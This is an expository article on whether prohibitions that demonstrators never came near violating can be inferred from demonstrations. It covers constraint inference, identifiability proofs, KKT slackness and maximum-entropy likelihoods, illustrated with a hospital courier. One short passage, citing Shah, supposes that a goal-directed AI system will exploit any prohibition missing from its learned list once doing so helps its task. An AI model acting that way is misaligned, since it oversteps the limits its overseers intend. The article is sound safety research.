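# Can prohibitions that demonstrators never came near violating be learned from demonstrations?

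## What a demonstration can show about a prohibition

Learning from demonstration teaches a machine a task without written instructions. Engineers record people or other machines doing the task well, and a program uses the recordings to choose its own actions. Each recorded course of action is a *demonstration*, and the person or machine performing it is the *demonstrator*.

Most tasks have prohibitions as well as goals. A driver wants to arrive, but must not hit anyone on the way. A *prohibition* here means a requirement never to perform certain acts or enter certain states, whatever the reward. Recordings of a careful driver contain no collisions, so a program that learns from them must infer what the driver would have refused to do from lawful behaviour alone. How well it can do this depends heavily on the prohibition.

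### A courier in a hospital

A courier carries blood samples from a hospital's laboratory to its emergency department. The shortest route runs through an isolation ward and takes four minutes. Couriers may not enter the ward, so this one uses the outer corridor, which takes six. Couriers also may not enter the records archive, a room whose only door opens onto the outer corridor. No sample ever has to go there. Finally, nobody may open the east stairwell door while the fire alarm is ringing. The alarm has not rung on any recorded day.

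Suppose a learner has a floor plan and a month of these walks, and knows that the courier wants to be quick. The courier spent two extra minutes on every trip. With no rule to follow, a courier in a hurry would have taken the four-minute route, so the learner can infer that something on that route is probably off limits. Walking through the ward is a *tempting violation*, meaning a forbidden course of action that would have served the task better than what the demonstrator did. It is tempting in the sense that it would have saved two minutes, whether or not the courier felt tempted.

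A courier could have entered the archive on any day, but doing so could only have made the trip longer. A courier who is allowed to enter will therefore take the same six-minute walk as one who is not. No alarm went off, so nobody had a chance to break the rule about the stairwell door or to visibly keep it.

The archive rule and the stairwell rule are both *untested prohibitions*, meaning that violating them was never tempting, or never possible, in any task demonstrated. Removing either rule or both from the hospital's rulebook would leave every recorded walk unchanged, so four different rulebooks fit the month of walks. If the courier always takes the best permitted route, it is easy to prove that more recordings of the same tasks would never distinguish these rulebooks. A new errand could test the archive rule. If the courier had to fetch a patient's file, with one copy in the archive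 and another across the site, a long walk to the far copy would be evidence for the rule. An errand could test the stairwell rule only if the alarm were ringing and the stairwell were the quick way.

To be useful, "coming near" a violation has to be measured by how much the demonstrator stood to gain from it, rather than by physical distance. The evidence about the ward is the time the courier loses by taking the outer corridor. That evidence is just as good if the corridor runs along the opposite side of the building and the courier never comes within a hundred metres of the ward. The courier also passes within an arm's length of the archive door several times a day, but this reveals nothing about whether the archive is prohibited, because the courier has nothing to gain by going in.

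Demonstrations may also test only part of a single rule. The ban on the ward covers its linen cupboard, but no one passes through the cupboard to get anywhere else. A learner who discovers that the ward's central passage is off limits still has no direct evidence about the cupboard.

### The same walks in formal terms

Researchers usually model a task like the courier's as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Each of the courier's states is a location together with whether the alarm is ringing, and the actions are taking the doors and corridors available there. The probabilities matter where the outcome is uncertain, as with a lift that may or may not come. The *reward* is a number that scores each step by how well it serves the task. Here it is −1 for each minute, so the walk through the ward scores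 −4 and the walk round it scores −6. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The recorded courier's policy at the laboratory exit is to turn towards the outer corridor with probability one.

A *constraint* is the formal version of a prohibition. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines it as a set of state-action pairs that violate some specification of the system. The ward constraint contains every pair whose state lies inside the ward. The stairwell constraint contains only one pair, opening the door while standing at it during an alarm, so it does not include opening the door when there is no alarm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a softer version, which attaches a cost to each act and requires the expected total to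 stay under a limit. A limit above the minimum allows a costly act if it is rare enough.

To recognize the detour, the learner needs a *nominal model*, which predicts how the demonstrator would act if the prohibition did not exist. Here, the model combines the floor plan with the assumption that the courier is in a hurry, and it predicts the four-minute route. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two ways to get a nominal model. A generic model is deliberately broad, like their car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A baseline model describes the same system at an earlier time. For their baseline, they recorded people walking across an empty space and learned a reward from those walks, then used later walks to detect an added obstacle. In the hospital, the baseline would come from walks recorded before the ward closed to couriers.

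The car example also shows that demonstrations alone may not distinguish a prohibition from a physical limit. On a given road, the car never exceeds 100 km/h because the law forbids it, and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Scobee and Sastry treat both as constraints. Similarly, if the courier pushes a trolley and the ward has a step at its entrance, the courier would take the same six-minute walk even without a rule. Inferring a rule from the walk therefore depends on whether the nominal model accurately describes what the courier can do.

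Given a good one, the reasoning is simple. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a demonstrator who takes the best permitted course. Write $\tau^*$ for the demonstrated course, $\tau$ for any other course that the demonstrator could physically have taken, and $R$ for total reward. Then

$$R(\tau) > R(\tau^*) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \text{ contains at least one forbidden step.}$$

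The left-hand side holds for the walk through the ward, since −4 is greater than −6. It fails for a walk that includes a look into the archive, since −7 is less than −6, and the formula then implies nothing about that walk. For a walk through the stairwell during an alarm, there is no $\tau$ to put into the formula.

"At least one" is a weak conclusion even where the formula applies. The courier's detour is consistent with a ban on the whole ward, on its entrance, or on one bed-bay in the middle. Chou and colleagues measured this kind of ambiguity on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Since each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, candidate regions. Four safe walks, used only as proof that the cells they crossed were permitted, cut the number to 256. Reasoning about the shorter walks that the demonstrator had passed up cut it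 to three. It could not fall further, because no task on that grid has a shorter walk through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

Something is *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. The forbidden region on that grid is not identifiable, although the learner has come very close to determining it. The archive rule is not identifiable from the courier's walks either, and the learner has made no progress towards determining it.

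### Copying the walk, pricing the ward, forbidding the ward

*Imitation learning*, one of several ways a program can use a month of walks, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward or a constraint. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program learns a direct mapping from states to actions. Liu and colleagues note that small prediction errors can cascade, because one wrong turn puts the program somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its next prediction is worse. A courier trained this way will avoid the ward as long as the hospital stays the same, but if the outer corridor is blocked, the recordings contain no action for it to copy.

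*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a demonstrator's reward function from their behaviour. The detour is then evidence that entering the ward lowers the courier's reward. *Constraint inference* means inferring constraints from behaviour, usually with the reward taken as known, so the detour is evidence that the ward is closed.

A ban and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior when conditions change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A learner can explain this by inferring either that a state on the short route is forbidden or that entering it carries a penalty greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the short route earns 8.5. If conditions on the longer route then worsen until it earns only 8, the learner that inferred a ban still takes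 it, but the learner that inferred a penalty takes the short route through the forbidden state.

This example also shows a limit of the ward evidence. A two-minute detour shows that the courier would give up at least two minutes to stay out, but not how much more. The rule is a prohibition because it closes the ward *whatever the reward*, and the constraint learner assumed that at the outset.

If the reward is also unknown, a prohibition is even harder to infer, because the courier may just like the windows along the outer corridor. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because, once a constraint becomes a penalty, it is unclear whether a movement served to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. Liu and colleagues call this assumption standard in the field, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations.

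A learner still needs a *default rule* for acts about which it has no evidence, such as entering the archive. It can assume they are permitted, assume they are forbidden, or ask. One option is to forbid every state that the demonstrator never visited. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and it would forbid entering the hospital canteen as well as the archive. Researchers more often prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which would permit entering both. Each of these defaults is right about only one of the two places, and the walks give no evidence for choosing between them. Getting both right requires another kind of information, such as a *negative example*, which is an act or course of action labelled as a violation, or the answer to a *counterfactual query*, which is a question about whether an act that nobody performed would have been acceptable.

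### Why the question arose

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the case for treating prohibitions separately in *Following human norms*, a January 2019 post. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on learning what to do, while catastrophe comes from systems that do not know what *not* to do. He also thought that learning what not to do might be easier than learning human values in full, though he limited the claim to that comparison. People struggle even to define their values, yet they pick up their society's norms fairly well, which suggests that learning norms is a solvable problem. Shah thought existing techniques might extend to norms, as when a learner sees an unbroken vase and infers that one should not knock it over.

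Shah also raised the worry that, under this approach, a goal-directed system that is intelligent enough will probably find the nearest strategy that its list of prohibitions doesn't block. Untested prohibitions make this worry more serious. If the archive rule is missing from the learned list, the gap does no harm until the system gets an errand on which the archive is useful, and then the system will use it.

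In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski grants that behaviour carries a lot of information about norms, but holds that "you can't learn norms just by learning human behavior". His main example is language, where people make mistakes and a child has to separate them from correct usage, whereas a model trained to imitate text learns to reproduce the typos too. Stated rules are not enough on their own either, since fluent speakers cannot list the rules they follow. He concludes that a learner needs many kinds of feedback and should treat each as fallible.

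Jérémy, who reviewed the post with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language has no single correct usage to learn, because journalism and fiction have different norms. The review accepted without argument that observation is not enough. That seems right, but Demski's reason concerns records that contain errors. The courier makes no errors, and the archive rule is still missing from the record.

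Recent experiments have found a difficulty related to Demski's in language models. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group whose members obeyed an arbitrary rule about how to write messages and also shared some meaningless habits. The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and the better they followed the rule, the more they copied. One learned description demanded all four of the group's verbal tics, though only one was required. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did better in *NormGym* (2026). It was tested on eight norms it had already mastered, with an irrelevant habit added to everyone else's behaviour, and its performance held up on most of them but fell on the two that forbade a door. In one of those two, the other agents habitually alternated between moving one step and waiting one, and the model took the pauses for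 a rule about queueing and right of way. The pauses were visible at every other step, while a forbidden door may show up only as a door that nobody uses.

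## Proofs for demonstrators who choose the best permitted course

A door that nobody uses may be forbidden, or it may just lead nowhere useful. An ideal demonstrator, who always takes the highest-reward course the rules permit, is a useful starting point for working out when recordings can distinguish these cases. For this demonstrator, researchers can prove the most a learner could recover about the rules, given a perfect model of the task and unlimited data. Demonstrators who make mistakes leave different evidence, so they need different arguments.

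### Two rulebooks with the same record

Suppose the demonstrator follows a set of rules $K$, and the learner wants to know whether another prohibition, $P$, also applies. Let $\tau^*$ be the best course that $K$ and $P$ together permit. Suppose also that no course that $K$ permits but $P$ forbids earns more than $\tau^*$.

If we delete $P$, the demonstrator can also choose courses that break it. By assumption, these earn at most $R(\tau^*)$. Courses that keep to $P$ were already available, so they also earn at most $R(\tau^*)$. Therefore $\tau^*$ is still a best course, and the demonstrator has no reason to choose a different one.

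The argument assumes that no courses tie for best, or that the demonstrator breaks ties the same way under both rulebooks. Otherwise, if a walk through the archive took exactly six minutes, a courier with no archive rule might go that way on some days, and the recordings would differ.

If all this holds in every task shown, the recordings have the same distribution with and without $P$, so no algorithm that uses only the recordings, even a randomized one, can distinguish the two cases. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same result for rewards, that no estimator using only the recordings can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an algorithm answers "forbidden" for 90% of the months recorded in a hospital that has the archive rule. It will also answer "forbidden" for 90% of the months recorded in a hospital that lacks it.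 Its error rates in the two hospitals, 10% and 90%, add up to 100%, as they would if it ignored the recordings and flipped a biased coin.

A cleverer algorithm or a longer record doesn't help, and any preference for one rulebook has to come from the learner's default rule.

The argument considers removing only $P$ while the other rules stay in force, so one prohibition can mask the effect of another. Suppose the short route through the ward has two doors in a row, each closed by a separate rule. Lifting either rule alone leaves the route blocked, so the courier's walk stays the same. Neither rule is identifiable on its own, although lifting both would save two minutes a trip. The learner can establish only that at least one door is off limits.

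### What the passed-up courses reveal

Run in the other direction, the reasoning gives the learner its evidence: a possible course that would have earned more must break some rule. Chou and colleagues built an algorithm on this fact. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ an unknown label $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. Each demonstrated course supplies an equation, and each cheaper course that the demonstrator passed up supplies an inequality:

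$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstrated course}} O(z) = 0, \qquad\qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper course}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

The algorithm searches for lower-cost courses by making random changes to the demonstration, keeping only those that reduce the cost and are physically possible. To test whether a cell is certainly forbidden, it provisionally labels the cell permitted and searches for a labelling of the other cells that fits the data. If there is none, the cell is forbidden in every labelling consistent with the data.

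The inequality reveals little when the lower-cost course is long. If that course has seven cells and the first and last are known to be permitted, the inequality rules out only one of the 32 possible labellings of the other five, the one in which all five are permitted. If the lower-cost course differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be prohibited, which halves the number of possible labellings. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short pieces of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed. This works when costs add up along the course, because a lower-cost piece then lowers the cost of the whole course.

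Their five-by-five grid with the U-shaped forbidden region shows how the equations and inequalities combine. Walk by walk, the number of candidate regions falls from $2^{25}$ as follows:

| Safe walks seen | Candidates left, using only the cells walked on | Candidates left, also treating shorter walks as forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

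The 256 in the last row is $2^8$, so the four walks left eight cells uncrossed. The shorter walks prove that six of these are forbidden. They prove only that at least one of the other two is forbidden, which leaves three of the four possible labellings for that pair. The two doors on the ward route were ambiguous in the same way.

The lower half of the table also shows that the learner learned nothing more about what was forbidden after the second walk. The third and fourth walks each divide both counts by exactly four, which is the effect of finding that two more cells are permitted, so the shorter walks that the demonstrator passed up ruled out nothing new.

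### Only the edge, unless the learner knows the shape

Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on how far into a forbidden region this kind of certainty can reach. If the demonstrator moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, every state the learner can be certain is forbidden lies within $\Delta x$ of the region's boundary (Theorem 1).

The learner can be sure that a state is forbidden only if some course through it is better than the demonstrated one and every other state on that course is known to be permitted. The states just before and just after it are then outside the forbidden region, and each is at most $\Delta x$ away. So the state itself can be no deeper than $\Delta x$ inside the region.

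Suppose the isolation ward is 20 metres deep, and the courier covers at most 1.5 metres in a time step. However many walks the learner is given, it can identify only the outermost 1.5 metres with certainty. In continuous time, the steps become arbitrarily small, so this shell shrinks to the boundary.

The missing interior may not matter much for an agent that walks, because it can't get there without crossing the boundary. The interior becomes important when a task starts inside the region or when the agent can enter another way, such as through a ceiling hatch.

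The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the learner often identifies less than the whole shell. A demonstrator who wants the shortest path and walks along a long straight wall is already taking the shortest route between any two points on that wall. Stepping into the forbidden side would make the walk longer, so the inequality never applies there. For this reason, the region identified as certainly forbidden in one experiment by Chou and colleagues left out the parts near long straight edges. The dynamics may also allow only one sequence of movements from the start to the goal in the time available. The learner then has no alternative to compare with the demonstration and learns nothing about what is forbidden.

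A learner that knows the general form of the rule can do much better. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) assume that the forbidden region has a known kind of shape but unknown measurements. If it is an axis-aligned rectangle and two points are forbidden, the whole box between them must be forbidden too. In their example, two demonstrations around a rectangular obstacle fix all four sides exactly. The theorem changes under this assumption, so that the learner can be certain of whatever the outer shell and the assumed shape together imply.

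A learner that knows the shape of the forbidden region can also prove that unvisited places are *permitted*. Suppose the forbidden states form one unbroken stretch of a line. The demonstrator has visited two points, and a better course than the one the demonstrator took passes between them, so the forbidden stretch must lie in the gap. Everything outside the gap is then permitted. A grid learner that assumes nothing about shape can never prove that an unvisited place is permitted.

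A rule about a measurable property, such as slope, applies even more widely. In the 2018 paper, a robot crossing hilly ground must avoid slopes steeper than 0.05, where it would slip. The algorithm recovered that limit exactly from a single path, and the limit applies to every hillside.

The learner can infer these additional prohibitions only because of the assumption. If it knows that hospital rules always close whole rooms, evidence that the ward's central passage is closed is also evidence that the ward's linen cupboard is closed. But it has no evidence about the archive, which is a different room. To infer that the archive is closed too, it would need an assumption that links the two rooms, such as "couriers may not enter rooms that hold information about patients". A month of detours round an isolation ward gives no reason to adopt that assumption.

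### Slack constraints drop out of the equations

Engineers who work with continuous movements usually write the demonstrator's problem as an optimization: minimize a cost $J(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le 0$, where $g$ describes the rule. Under mild technical conditions, a solution $x^*$ satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which say that there is a number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, such that

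$$\nabla J(x^*) + \lambda \nabla g(x^*) = 0, \qquad g(x^*) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x^*) = 0.$$

The last condition is *complementary slackness*. If the demonstrator stays strictly inside the limit, $g(x^*)$ is negative, so $\lambda$ must be zero. The first equation then becomes $\nabla J(x^*) = 0$, and the rule no longer appears in it.

Suppose a porter pushes a trolley at the permitted speed $v$, in km/h, that minimizes $(v-5)^2$. Under a speed limit of 3, the porter goes at 3. The slope of the function there is −4, so the multiplier is 4, and the learner can tell that a constraint is limiting the porter's speed. Under a limit of 8, the porter goes at 5, where the slope is zero, so the multiplier is zero too. The recording would be the same under any other limit above 5, or with no limit.

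The learner can infer from the second recording that 5 km/h is permitted, because the condition $g(x^*) \le 0$ still holds. When a rule is slack, though, a demonstration gives no evidence of what the rule prohibits.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) uses these conditions to infer constraints without sampling courses that score better on the demonstrator's objective. The learner looks for a constraint and multipliers that would make every demonstration satisfy the equations. Each new demonstration adds unknowns, so the paper stresses that demonstrations should be informative about the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) and *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) start from the same equations. The 2021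 paper doesn't require the learner to know the form of the constraint in advance. However, a more flexible description of the constraint still leaves its term multiplied by zero when a demonstration never reaches it.

The multiplier also measures how quickly the cost would fall if the rule were loosened slightly. In the porter's case, raising the limit would lower the cost at a rate of 4 per km/h. But the multiplier's value is specific to one task. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues replaced a forbidden rectangle with a penalty for each step inside it, and found that a penalty of 0.15 was enough to reproduce both demonstrations. From other starting points, the best path under the same penalty could go straight through the rectangle.

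Comparing whole routes can reveal prohibitions that the KKT conditions do not. The KKT conditions describe a *local* optimum, a course that no small change improves. The courier in the outer corridor is nowhere near the ward, and a small change to the walk leads only into the corridor wall. The ward rule is therefore slack along the whole walk, and its multiplier is zero. Yet without the rule, the courier would take a different route and save two minutes. A slack rule is certain to be irrelevant only when every local optimum is also the best course overall, which is not the case in a building with several corridors.

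In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out that equations evaluated only on lawful demonstrations give little direct information about forbidden behaviour elsewhere, and their algorithm adds simulated alternatives. They also prove a sharper version of the rule about passed-up courses. Suppose the learner replaces the next $H$ actions at any moment in the demonstration and then continues in the best permitted way. If the total reward is higher than the demonstrator's, at least one of those $H$ steps breaks the constraint, which confines the violation to a short window. In practice, the value of the best permitted continuation has to be estimated, because it depends on the constraint that the learner is looking for.

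### A cost of zero by convention

An algorithm that infers constraints has to assign some value to every act, including those about which the demonstrations are uninformative. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show where these values come from. Their learner knows the rewards and looks for a cost function $c(s,a)$ that would make the demonstrator's policy the best permitted one. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, they compute the *reward advantage* $A(s,a)$, which is the extra reward from taking that action once and then following the demonstrator's policy. For a strict prohibition, where the total cost must be zero, every action falls into one of three cases. The courier's choices illustrate them, if each route counts as a single action:

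| Case | Does the demonstrator ever do it? | Reward advantage | Inferred cost | Courier's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | Yes | Any | Zero | Taking the outer corridor |
| Constraint-violating | No | Positive | Above zero | Cutting through the ward (+2) |
| Non-critical | No | Zero or negative | Zero | Looking into the archive (−1) |

The outer corridor and the archive both get a cost of zero, but for different reasons. The corridor's cost is zero because the demonstrator uses it, and a demonstrator who obeys the rules would not use a forbidden corridor. For the archive, Yue and colleagues first prove that *any* cost, from zero to the maximum, leaves the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. They then set the cost to zero because they define the problem as finding the smallest set of violations that explains the behaviour. This zero is a convention, and setting the cost to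 the maximum would fit the recordings equally well.

Whether a tied alternative counts as forbidden depends on the definition. In introducing the lemma, Yue and colleagues suggest that an alternative the demonstrator does not take must be forbidden if it earns exactly as much as the demonstrator's course. The lemma, however, places such alternatives among the non-critical actions and gives them a cost of zero. Inferring that the alternative is forbidden is reasonable if the demonstrator would choose at random between equally good courses, but not if the demonstrator takes one of them out of habit.

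They prove a related result for softer rules, which allow some cost up to a limit. Either the demonstrator reaches the limit, or no action that the demonstrator avoids would have brought more reward. If the demonstrator were below the limit and such an action existed, the demonstrator could have taken it some of the time without exceeding the limit. This is again complementary slackness, in which a limit that isn't reached has no effect on behaviour.

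*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the exact search for the smallest set as intractable, so algorithms can build the set greedily instead.

The convention also affects what a guarantee of convergence means. Yue and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their two algorithms have a high probability of coming as close as desired to the true set of feasible cost functions. But even the cost functions in that true set assign zero cost to all non-critical actions, so an algorithm can meet the guarantee and never find the archive rule.

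Experiments by Yue and colleagues bear this out. They tested the algorithms in four grid worlds and measured how closely the inferred constraints overlapped with the true ones. In two of the four, the overlap levelled off below a perfect match because, they explain, the missing constraints had no influence on the demonstrator's best behaviour. The learned policies still came to match the demonstrator's in both reward and safety, so testing them only on the demonstrated task would not reveal that some constraints were missing.

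### Learning where failure becomes inevitable

Even when a prohibition shapes the demonstrator's behaviour, a learner may recover something other than the prohibition. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting any trees. The rule forbids only being where a tree is. But a car two metres from a trunk and heading for it at speed will hit it whatever the driver does, so a careful driver avoids that state too. In control theory, the states that already count as violations form the *failure set*. The *backward reachable tube* is the larger set of states from which a violation is inevitable.

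Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who avoids the failure set and a driver who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. A policy that never reaches the failure set never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to failure later. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the tube stays out of the failure set, because the tube contains it. Here again, recordings of that car cannot show whether the driver was following the rule "do not hit the tree" or "do not be two metres from the tree at this speed".

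They go on to prove that a standard type of algorithm returns the tube. It compares how often two agents visit each state $s$: the demonstrator, and an agent that pursues the same reward with no constraint. The inferred constraint is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{unconstrained}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of visits. It is infinite wherever the unconstrained agent goes and the demonstrator never does.

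This second proof needs a stronger assumption than the first. The demonstrator must act with some randomness and visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally. A courier who always takes the best route doesn't meet this assumption, so the formula would forbid the canteen as well as the ward. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest that demonstrations of many different tasks come closer to it.

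They tested the result on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. For each version, they trained a constraint learner on demonstrations from about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, and separately computed the true tube. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the tubes. The match was approximate, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations, and the test covered only one simple system. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suspect that researchers have often tested with agile systems, which would explain why many assumed that the learner recovers the true rule.

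The difference appears when a constraint learned from one vehicle is used in another. A constraint learned from a very agile car works for a clumsy one if the clumsy car plans ahead using its own dynamics. But an agile car using a constraint learned from a clumsy one must keep the clumsy car's margins, so it avoids places where it would be safe and may have no permitted route left. These errors are overly cautious, unlike the missing archive rule, but the learner has still mistaken a limit of the clumsy car's steering for part of the rule.

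As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose recording demonstrators with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. They have not yet tested this. In their analysis, a more agile vehicle's tube lies inside a less agile one's, so the overlap is the tube of the most agile demonstrator. To recover the tree itself, the learner would need recordings of a vehicle that can drive right up to the trunk and still turn away, on a trip where doing so saves time.

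## Probability arguments for demonstrators who sometimes choose badly

Real couriers do not always take the best permitted route, because they get tired, miss a turning, or stop to look at something. This makes each walk harder to interpret, but their walks together can contain evidence that an ideal courier's walks lack. A courier who sometimes wastes time would occasionally do so in the records archive unless a rule kept them out. If they never enter it over many walks, that is evidence of such a rule.

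### Better courses are likelier, but none is certain

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard model of such a demonstrator, which they built for noisy recordings of real driving. It gives each possible course $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all possible courses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better courses. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches the ideal one who always takes the best course.

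Suppose the courier has only three options: the ward route (−4), the outer corridor (−6), and the outer corridor with a look into the archive (−7). With $\beta = 1$ and no rules, the courier takes them on about 84%, 11% and 4% of trips. Scobee and Sastry represent a prohibition by setting the probability of every option that breaks it to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion, so the demonstrator can be inefficient but never breaks a rule. With the ward closed, the courier takes the corridor without looking into the archive on 73% of trips and looks in on the other 27%.

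### What a clean record is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator would violate a prohibition in one demonstration if that prohibition did not exist and all the other rules did. Imposing the prohibition removes a share $p$ of the sum $Z$, so every remaining course becomes more likely by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. For $N$ independent demonstrations without a violation, the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry maximize therefore gives

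$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{prohibition})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{no prohibition})} = (1-p)^{-N}.$$

The table shows how many clean demonstrations it takes to favour the prohibition by a factor of 20.

| Chance of a violation without the rule, $p$ | Factor from one clean demonstration | Clean demonstrations needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1.053 | 59 |
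| 0.001 | 1.001 | 2,995 |
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

When $p$ is small, the number needed is roughly $3/p$.

For the archive, $p$ is 0.27 when $\beta = 1$, so ten clean walks are enough. A more efficient courier reveals less. At $\beta = 5$ the learner needs 447 walks, and at $\beta = 10$ about 66,000. As $\beta$ grows without limit, $p$ falls to zero and the rule becomes unidentifiable again. The most informative courier is thus one who dawdles but keeps the rules. (Noisy choices can help a learner identify rewards too.)

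Dawdling does not help a learner infer the stairwell rule, because the rule cannot be broken without an alarm, so $p$ is zero at every value of $\beta$. Noise in demonstrators' choices can make a prohibition learnable from many demonstrations even if they were never tempted to break it, but only if they had the opportunity to break it.

### Priors and wrong estimates

The factor multiplies the learner's starting odds. A learner that began with even odds on the archive rule would reach about 95% after evidence with a factor of 20. A learner that expected one room in a hundred to be closed would reach only 17% from the same evidence, and at $p = 0.05$ it would need 147 clean walks to reach 95%. Scobee and Sastry assume that all the constraints under consideration start out equally likely. If $p$ is zero, the odds do not change.

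The learner also has to estimate $p$, because it never sees the courier without the rule. If it puts $p$ at 0.05 when the true value is 0.001, then 59 clean walks seem to favour a ban by a factor of 20, when the correct factor is 1.06. The learner may then infer a prohibition that doesn't exist, while underestimating $p$ can make it miss a real one.

The maximum-entropy model can cause such mistakes because it counts every route as a separate option, even when several are nearly the same. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route round an obstacle on a map. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there and just as short. The model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. If a learner used the model's prediction and saw five people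 in a row avoid the right-hand side, it would compute a factor of about 1,550 in favour of a ban there. With the observed share, the factor would be 86.

Bobu and colleagues propose a model that gives less weight to routes resembling many others. Its prediction of 47.5% for the left did not differ significantly from the observed share.

The formula also treats demonstrations as independent, but people have habits. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is better. The maximum-entropy model still predicts route B on the fifth day. A constraint learner that relied on this model would treat the four trips as separate pieces of evidence that B is closed, although a single habit may explain them all. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so that early choices help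 predict later ones. In a cooperative cooking game, their model predicted people's actions far more accurately than the maximum-entropy model did.

When demonstrators act from habit, a long record from one of them can provide little evidence of a rule. Suppose that, without an archive rule, one courier in twenty would look into the archive on every walk and the other nineteen never would. For a randomly chosen courier, $p$ is 0.05, but after one clean walk, further walks by the same person add no evidence, so even a year of them favours the rule by a factor of only 1.05. To reach a factor of 20, the learner needs a clean walk from each of 59 different couriers.

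### Trials on a grid and with volunteers

Scobee and Sastry used the likelihood to derive an algorithm that adds one constraint at a time. The algorithm computes the share of expected trajectories that would include each state, action and labelled feature of the environment. It forbids whichever has the largest share among those that appear in no demonstration, then recomputes the shares and repeats.

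Their stopping rule matters as much as their likelihood. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the mismatch between predicted and observed courses by less than a threshold. They measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In their model, a new constraint reduces it by exactly $-\ln(1-p)$. With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm accepts a constraint only if $p$ is above about 0.095, however many demonstrations it has. It would leave out a ban with $p = 0.05$ even after a million demonstrations without a violation, which by the formula would be overwhelming evidence.

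Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid, using 100 simulated demonstrations from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It recovered constraints on states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. They explain that an agent would rarely choose that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

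The algorithm made the opposite error, selecting more false constraints, when it had fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. The effect of sample size is consistent with the formula, since a permitted move that appears in 10% of courses has a 59% chance of being absent from five demonstrations and almost no chance of being absent from 100. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour could match the recordings closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false, so a close match was poor evidence that the learner had found the right rules.

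In the second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on a floor, which the algorithm divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but did not mark every square of it. The marked squares already made visits to the rest unlikely, so marking the rest would have explained little more about the volunteers' paths. The algorithm also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold might have filled in the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false squares.

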